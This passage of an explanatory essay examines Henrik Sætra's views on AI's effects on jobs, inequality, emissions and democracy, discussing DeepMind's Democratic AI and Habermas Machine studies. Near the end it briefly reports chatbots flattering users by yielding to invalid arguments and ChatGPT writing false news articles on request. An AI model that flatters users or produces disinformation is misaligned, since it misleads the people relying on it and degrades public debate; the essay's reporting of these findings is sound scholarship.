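We can't tell from the study whether the company will need fewer agents. If agents resolve 15% more problems per hour and the number of problems stays the same, the company needs about 13% fewer hours (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87). It could cut those hours, or use them to answer more customers or spend longer on difficult cases. The assistant also only advised agents, and a system that handles the whole conversation could affect jobs quite differently.

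National job figures would include people whom companies never hired, whom a study of existing staff leaves out. But interest rates, foreign competition and earlier over-hiring affect employment at the same time as AI. A fall in office jobs after the release of ChatGPT would be consistent with Sætra's fear, but it wouldn't show that AI caused the fall. Showing that would require comparing similar firms or occupations that took up AI at different times, and following both their hiring and their output.

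### Who receives the gains

The customer-support study suggests that AI can reduce inequality inside a firm, since the weakest workers caught up somewhat with the best. This seems to be partly because the assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations and spread their methods to everyone else. That is good for beginners, but less obviously good for experienced agents whose skill used to be scarce.

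Sætra asks who owns the system that now holds those methods. As in his example of teaching software, the profits may go to the countries that built it. In *AI in Context and the Sustainable Development Goals*, he attributed this partly to unequal access to data and computing power. A support centre in a poorer country could therefore become more productive and pay a growing share of its income to a supplier in California. The gap between the two countries could widen even though the centre's own staff would be more equal.

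In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making*, Capraro and colleagues (2024) similarly thought that generative AI could raise productivity and create jobs, but that the benefits would probably be uneven. The later study of support agents confirms the productivity gain in one workplace. It provides little evidence about how income is divided between workers, employers and AI companies, where Sætra expects problems. His argument about ownership is plausible, but a gain in problems resolved per hour is not evidence for or against it. Testing it would require data on wages, profits and the prices that AI suppliers charge.

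### Electricity and emissions

Although Sætra criticizes techno-solutionism, he is relatively unconcerned about AI's direct emissions. He compares them with those of construction, as in the risk matrix. In the February 2023 interview, he said he would accept a fairly large increase in AI's emissions if AI could help the concrete and building industries cut theirs even slightly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that construction emits 1,000 units and AI emits 20. If AI helped cut construction emissions by 1%, it would save 10 units, so AI's own emissions could grow by half before they cancelled the saving. But the saving only counts if the builders would not have made the cut anyway. It also matters which AI is growing. A system that reduces the concrete in a bridge may save many times what it emits, while one that makes profile pictures adds emissions and saves nothing, as Sætra pointed out.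 In 2021 he had also noted that companies used AI to extract oil and gas more efficiently just as much as they used it to plan wind farms.

The International Energy Agency (2025), an intergovernmental body, estimated in *Energy and AI* that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption. It expected their use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These totals include email, video streaming and ordinary business software, although people often quote them as if they were AI's consumption alone. The agency expected servers with specialised chips, which mainly run AI, to account for almost half of the growth, or roughly 250 of the additional 530 terawatt-hours.

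Figures for a single product are much less reliable. At the end of 2023 Sætra told Pondering AI that estimates for ChatGPT varied wildly and that there was "a lot of guesswork". He wanted the law to require companies to disclose the environmental effects of both training and running their systems. He also called for life-cycle assessment, which counts a product's effects from raw materials to disposal and so would include making the chips. He thought some of this should be easy, since ChatGPT ran on Microsoft's cloud service and Microsoft advertised that it could give customers such numbers.

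The reports that companies already publish had not impressed him. He had read those of Google and Microsoft and found that the figures revealed little about AI, while the text bragged about good projects. His own proposal, the AI ESG protocol, keeps a set of general figures for every company, such as greenhouse gas emissions, and adds more detailed questions for particular sectors and activities. ("ESG" stands for environmental, social and governance matters.)

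A company that halves the electricity it uses per request can truthfully report a large improvement, but if its customers send three times as many requests, its total consumption rises by 50%. The company would need to disclose both its consumption per request and its total consumption, and preferably what people were using the system for, before anyone could make Sætra's comparison with concrete.

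## Democracy and the use of information

If AI's benefits depend on political choices, as Sætra thinks, it matters how AI affects the way people make them. He now worries that it weakens skills and habits that democracy needs. But five years before he published a book on the subject, he defended the idea of letting AI do much of the governing.

### A defence of rule by AI

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), Sætra asked whether a society should let AI make its policies. Technocracy usually means rule by technical experts. In his version, AI systems replace the experts, while citizens or their politicians still choose society's goals.

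The defence has three premises. A society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics. It should then adopt the policies that do best by that standard. Finally, AI is better than people at finding such policies in certain areas, such as science, engineering and the wider economy. Sætra did not believe that the AI of 2020 could do this, but he assumed it to see what else might be wrong with the idea.

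To keep technical details out of the way, he imagined a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People enter goals and constraints, and the box returns policies. It has beaten human experts in rigorous tests and made no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra considered five objections to using it, or an AI system like it:

- people need to take full part in politics to be satisfied
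- they will not accept a government as legitimate if they take no part in it
- computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing
- nobody can follow the system's reasoning, so nobody fully controls it
- it is unclear who answers for the results

Sætra answered several objections to AI technocracy by arguing that present governments do no better. Few people take an active part in politics now, and politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Under an AI technocracy, citizens would still debate society's values, and might find that debate easier to join than one about tax law. A council could supervise the machines, or the law could hold their producers responsible. He concluded that the objections fail if people keep democratic control over the goals and can step in when the system goes wrong.

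The comparison with present governments has limits. Danaher had already argued that existing secrecy does not justify more of it, and a member of parliament who doesn't understand one economist's model can at least ask another economist.

A bigger problem is that values and policies don't divide neatly. A town's residents may agree that they want clean air and a lively centre, but they find out how much they want each when someone proposes closing the main street to cars. If an AI system makes that decision, they have one less chance to learn how much each matters to them.

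### How his view changed

Sætra gradually came round to a similar objection. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) complained that AI researchers used the word "democratic" too loosely, such as for any system that finds the most popular policy. They described three fuller accounts of democracy. In Joseph Schumpeter's account, voters choose between competing leaders, who then govern. Robert Dahl's stresses the role of organised groups. The third, deliberative democracy, builds on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and holds that democratic decisions get their legitimacy from citizens exchanging reasons, not from voting alone. People may change their minds as they talk, and a program that adds up fixed preferences cannot account for this.

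At a seminar at the University of Oslo in spring 2023, Sætra still argued that none of the five objections defeats AI technocracy. But he now concluded from this that people who value democracy may need better arguments for it.

In July 2024, Sætra published *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, an essay for the political science site The Loop. He thought AI could expose people to other views or help identify effective climate policies. But he argued that when citizens meet, they are puzzled by each other's quirks, become curious and try to understand one another, so AI should "facilitate deliberation, not replace it".

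In the 2025 interview with Pondering AI, Sætra said that people keep revising their society's goals through politics, so no one can hand those goals to an effective system as a fixed target. This is hard to reconcile with his 2020 article, where a society first finds its values and AI then finds the policies. The change is smaller than the titles of his works suggest, since the earlier case was hypothetical and he had always wanted people to control the goals. Still, he had treated the political process mainly as a way to reach good policies, and he now values it for what people learn by taking part.

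His view of echo chambers, where people hear mostly opinions like their own, also changed. In the 2024 essay he wrote that the evidence did not support fears that they increase polarisation. A year later he told Pondering AI, without explaining the change, that such effects were a danger and that current AI made them worse.

### The argument of the 2025 book

The book is *How to Save Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Sætra published in Norwegian as *Hvordan redde demokratiet fra kunstig intelligens*. A reviewer in the business newspaper Dagens Næringsliv called it important, interesting and uneven. Sætra set out its main argument in English in the 2025 interview.

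Sætra begins with individual citizens, who need to understand information longer than a few bullet points, pick out what matters, and put their own case in a way that a particular listener might respond to. People now use AI for all of this, so they get less practice, and he thinks they get worse at it.

Suppose a council wants to close a village school and publishes a 40-page report. A parent asks a chatbot to summarise it and then to write a letter of objection. The council receives 300 such letters and has an AI system summarise them. This saves everyone time, and the council may have a fair picture of the objections. But the parent has not had to work out why the council wants to close the school, and no councillor has read what any parent wrote.

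Sætra also suggests that chatbots may change what people expect of each other. A chatbot is available to talk at any hour, often praises its user and requires nothing in return. Someone who spends a lot of time with one may demand more of other people and tire of them sooner, because people are harder to deal with.

The same change can affect people's relationship with the state. If a government replaces its staff with chatbots, people may come to see themselves as customers who judge the service and demand their rights, rather than as citizens who also have a duty to take part. It may also become harder to know who is accountable. This worry seems exaggerated for renewing a passport, where most people just want the document, but it is much more serious for someone who has lost a disability benefit and wants a person to explain the decision.

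Finally, Sætra defends slow politics against the temptation to speed it up. Democratic decisions take a long time and are often visibly flawed, but people learn what others want in the meetings, and they get better at politics by taking part. He thinks local government is especially valuable for this, though it can be frustrating, because people can actually meet at that level.

The last point would hold even if AI didn't harm anyone's skills. The claim about lost practice is a prediction, and less obvious than it sounds. People have long let newspapers, parties and trade unions summarise politics for them, and Sætra himself wants to protect newspapers partly because they do this. So whether a summary does harm depends on whether people would otherwise have read the report or ignored the matter.

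### Democratic AI

Sætra's main examples of what can go wrong are two systems from Google DeepMind. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes using AI to design rules for sharing money. In the study's game, four players received coins and decided each round how many to keep and how many to put in a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a set of rules determined how much each player got back. In most versions, one player started with more coins than the other three.

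Selfish players can ruin the game. Each contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, so if the four players share the fund equally, each gets 0.4. The group gains 0.6 coins, but the contributor loses 0.6. Under equal sharing, contributions fell over time.

The researchers first trained simulated players to imitate how people played and voted. An AI system then tried sharing rules on these simulated players and learned which rules won votes. Real people then played under the AI's rules and a rival scheme, and voted on which to use in a final round for money. The main tests against standard schemes had 2,508 participants. In a further test, 61 trained people took the AI's place, and 244 new players compared them with the AI.

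| Rival scheme | How it shared the fund | Votes for the AI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | by coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | by share of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Trained people | as they saw fit, for £2 a vote | 63.3% |

The AI's rules mostly rewarded players for how much they gave relative to what they had, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The rules did not reliably beat the liberal egalitarian scheme when starting inequality was greatest.

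Sætra and colleagues objected to the name "Democratic AI" and called this experimental economics coupled with machine learning. Their objection is fair, because the players could choose between two finished schemes but could not propose a third or persuade each other. In one respect, however, the players were better off than most voters, because they had played under both schemes before choosing.

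### The Habermas Machine

The second system is closer to what Sætra means by democracy, so his criticism of it is more interesting. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the "Habermas Machine" to write statements that a divided group could support, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

Groups of about five spent roughly 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning drafts. The members ranked those, criticised the favourite in private, and then ranked a revised set.

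In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a group member who was trained for the role and could earn a bonus. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

The discussions also changed people's positions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides' shares of a group, so a group split four to one scored 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three large rounds of testing, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among another 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

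The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticism. People's own positions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

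### Better statements, poorer democracy

Sætra accepted these results. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a reply on the website of the magazine Communications of the ACM, he called the statistics sound but denied that the process was deliberation at all. The participants never spoke to each other and could have been sitting alone in pods.

Suppose five neighbours disagree about turning a car park into a playground. The machine proposes a sensible compromise, a playground with two parking spaces, and everyone approves. This may save them three evenings of angry argument, but they know each other no better than before. By arguing, they might have learned that the man who objected most drives his wife to dialysis three times a week. They would have remembered that in their next dispute, about a bus stop, and might have trusted him more.

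Sætra thought that much of the benefit of deliberation comes from the friction that the machine removes. He pointed out that Tessler and colleagues had not measured whether people came to trust or respect each other. He also feared that people would think a machine's statement was neutral and examine it less critically.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the machine's prospects, concedes that trust and empathy may suffer when people don't meet. It also reports that participants surveyed in the study often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. This counts against Sætra's suggestion in the 2025 interview that people might finish with no idea what the others wanted. The survey results don't answer his point about trust, because people can know an opponent's opinion and still distrust him.

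The essay also argues that AI could give more people a say in decisions that affect them, because it can take in far more opinions than a small group discussion can. Five neighbours who talk for three evenings may understand each other very well, but their decision also affects hundreds of people who weren't in the room. Tessler and colleagues tested only small groups, so this benefit hasn't yet been shown.

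The study had no groups that talked without the machine, which is the comparison needed to test Sætra's argument. A better test would assign some groups to talk, some to use the machine and some to do both, and compare how well each handled a second dispute. Doing both may well work best. The essay suggests that a human mediator could use the machine for first drafts, and Sætra has no objection to AI that supports people who are talking to each other.

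### Who gains and who loses practice

Formosa, Kashyap and Sahebi (2024), in *Generative AI and the Future of Democratic Citizenship*, are more hopeful about individuals as well. Deliberative democracy treats citizens as equals, but some people argue much better than others. A language model can help those who find it hard to look up information or put a case in writing. It can also point out weaknesses in someone's argument or explain the other side's. In an experiment they cite, an AI tool that intervened in online conversations about gun control improved the tone of the conversations and their quality, as reported by participants.

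Sætra also thinks AI could let many more people deliberate. Citizens' juries and similar events are usually small because moderators, experts and venues are expensive. A chatbot that informs people and moderates their discussions could run on the phones they already own.

In *Four ways AI is being used to strengthen democracies worldwide*, Sanders and Schneier likewise see opportunities alongside the risks. They accept that AI can concentrate power, but think that fair use of it can benefit good government. They argue this at greater length in their book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025).

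None of this refutes Sætra, and Formosa and colleagues share his fear that people will lose deliberative skills. But the harm and the benefit probably fall on different people. A retired teacher who lets a chatbot write all her letters to the council may lose some of her skill, while a recent immigrant who uses it to write his first one can now make his views known, and may learn something about how such letters work.

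To measure the loss of ability, researchers would have to randomly assign people to work with or without AI for some months, then ask them all to read a report and argue a case without help. If the AI group did worse, that would support Sætra. Finding only that people think less while a chatbot is helping them would be weaker evidence, because they could be saving effort without losing the ability. Formosa and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the effects on deliberative skills had not yet fully appeared.

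Formosa and colleagues cite some evidence of flattery by chatbots, a 2023 study in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave in to users' invalid arguments, even after reaching the right answer on their own. Those models are old now, but the finding shows why a chatbot can be a poor partner for practising argument. It doesn't show that chatbot users become less patient with other people.

### Exposure and effects on voters

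AI can also affect democracy through what people see during a campaign. It can produce false material quickly. In a study cited by Formosa and colleagues, researchers used a public language model to write 102 blog articles of health disinformation in 65 minutes. The company NewsGuard gave ChatGPT 100 false stories and got it to write convincing-looking news articles, essays or scripts for 80 of them. Deepfakes, AI-made videos of people doing or saying things they never did, have already appeared in politics in India, Pakistan and Slovakia.

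These figures and cases concern what people can make and circulate, not its effect on votes. A false video changes a vote only if a voter sees it, believes it and would otherwise have voted differently. Counts of AI-made campaign advertisements don't measure effects on votes either. They can show that campaigns have adopted the technology, and spending gives a rough idea of how many people saw the advertisements, but many of those people had already made up their minds. Some of the advertisements may also be ordinary ones that campaigns made more cheaply with AI.

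Experiments are better evidence of persuasion. The Habermas Machine study is one, in a way, since people's stated political positions shifted after about an hour with AI-written text but not when they only read each other's opinions. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But their system was designed to find agreement, while a campaign would use such a system to win. Their participants had also agreed to read what the machine wrote, whereas a voter can stop reading, hear the opposing side the next day, or forget it all before the election.

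It is therefore reasonable to believe that AI can change political opinions under favourable conditions, but we can't tell from the number of advertisements or fake videos how many votes it changes in a real election. Formosa and colleagues warn that people who know about deepfakes may also stop trusting genuine videos and the fellow citizens who post them, which is a danger even if no votes change.

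### Sætra's remedies

Sætra doesn't claim to have a quick fix, but in the interview with Pondering AI he started with education. Norwegians often say that the country needs more and better engineers to compete with Silicon Valley. He partly agrees, but wants schools and universities to combine technology with the humanities and social sciences, starting early. Pupils would learn how AI works, what democracy is for, and how one affects the other.

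Sætra expects the objection that narrower specialists will outcompete people educated in both technology and its effects on society. He answers that this depends on regulation. If it rewards companies for responsible products, they will need people who understand both. This is plausible, but it means the education may not help graduates compete until the regulation is in place.

Sætra supports the EU's Digital Services Act as well as the AI Act. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to moderate content and to be open about who buys advertising. He also argues that the design of platforms such as Facebook and X can encourage or discourage respectful discussion, and that governments may have to step in if the companies don't take responsibility. He regrets that the EU has begun to scale back some of its protections for the sake of growth.

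Sætra thinks newspapers also need help, because they are losing advertisers and subscribers, and readers who get the news from a chatbot have little reason to visit a newspaper's site. He likes Canada's approach of making large technology companies share revenue with local journalism.

These rules address some of Sætra's worries better than others. Open records of who bought an advertisement would help a journalist trace a misleading campaign, and money for a local paper might pay for someone to read the council's 40-page report. But no platform law will make the parents read it or argue with the council in person. Sætra relies mostly on schools and local politics for that, where people can still practice these skills.
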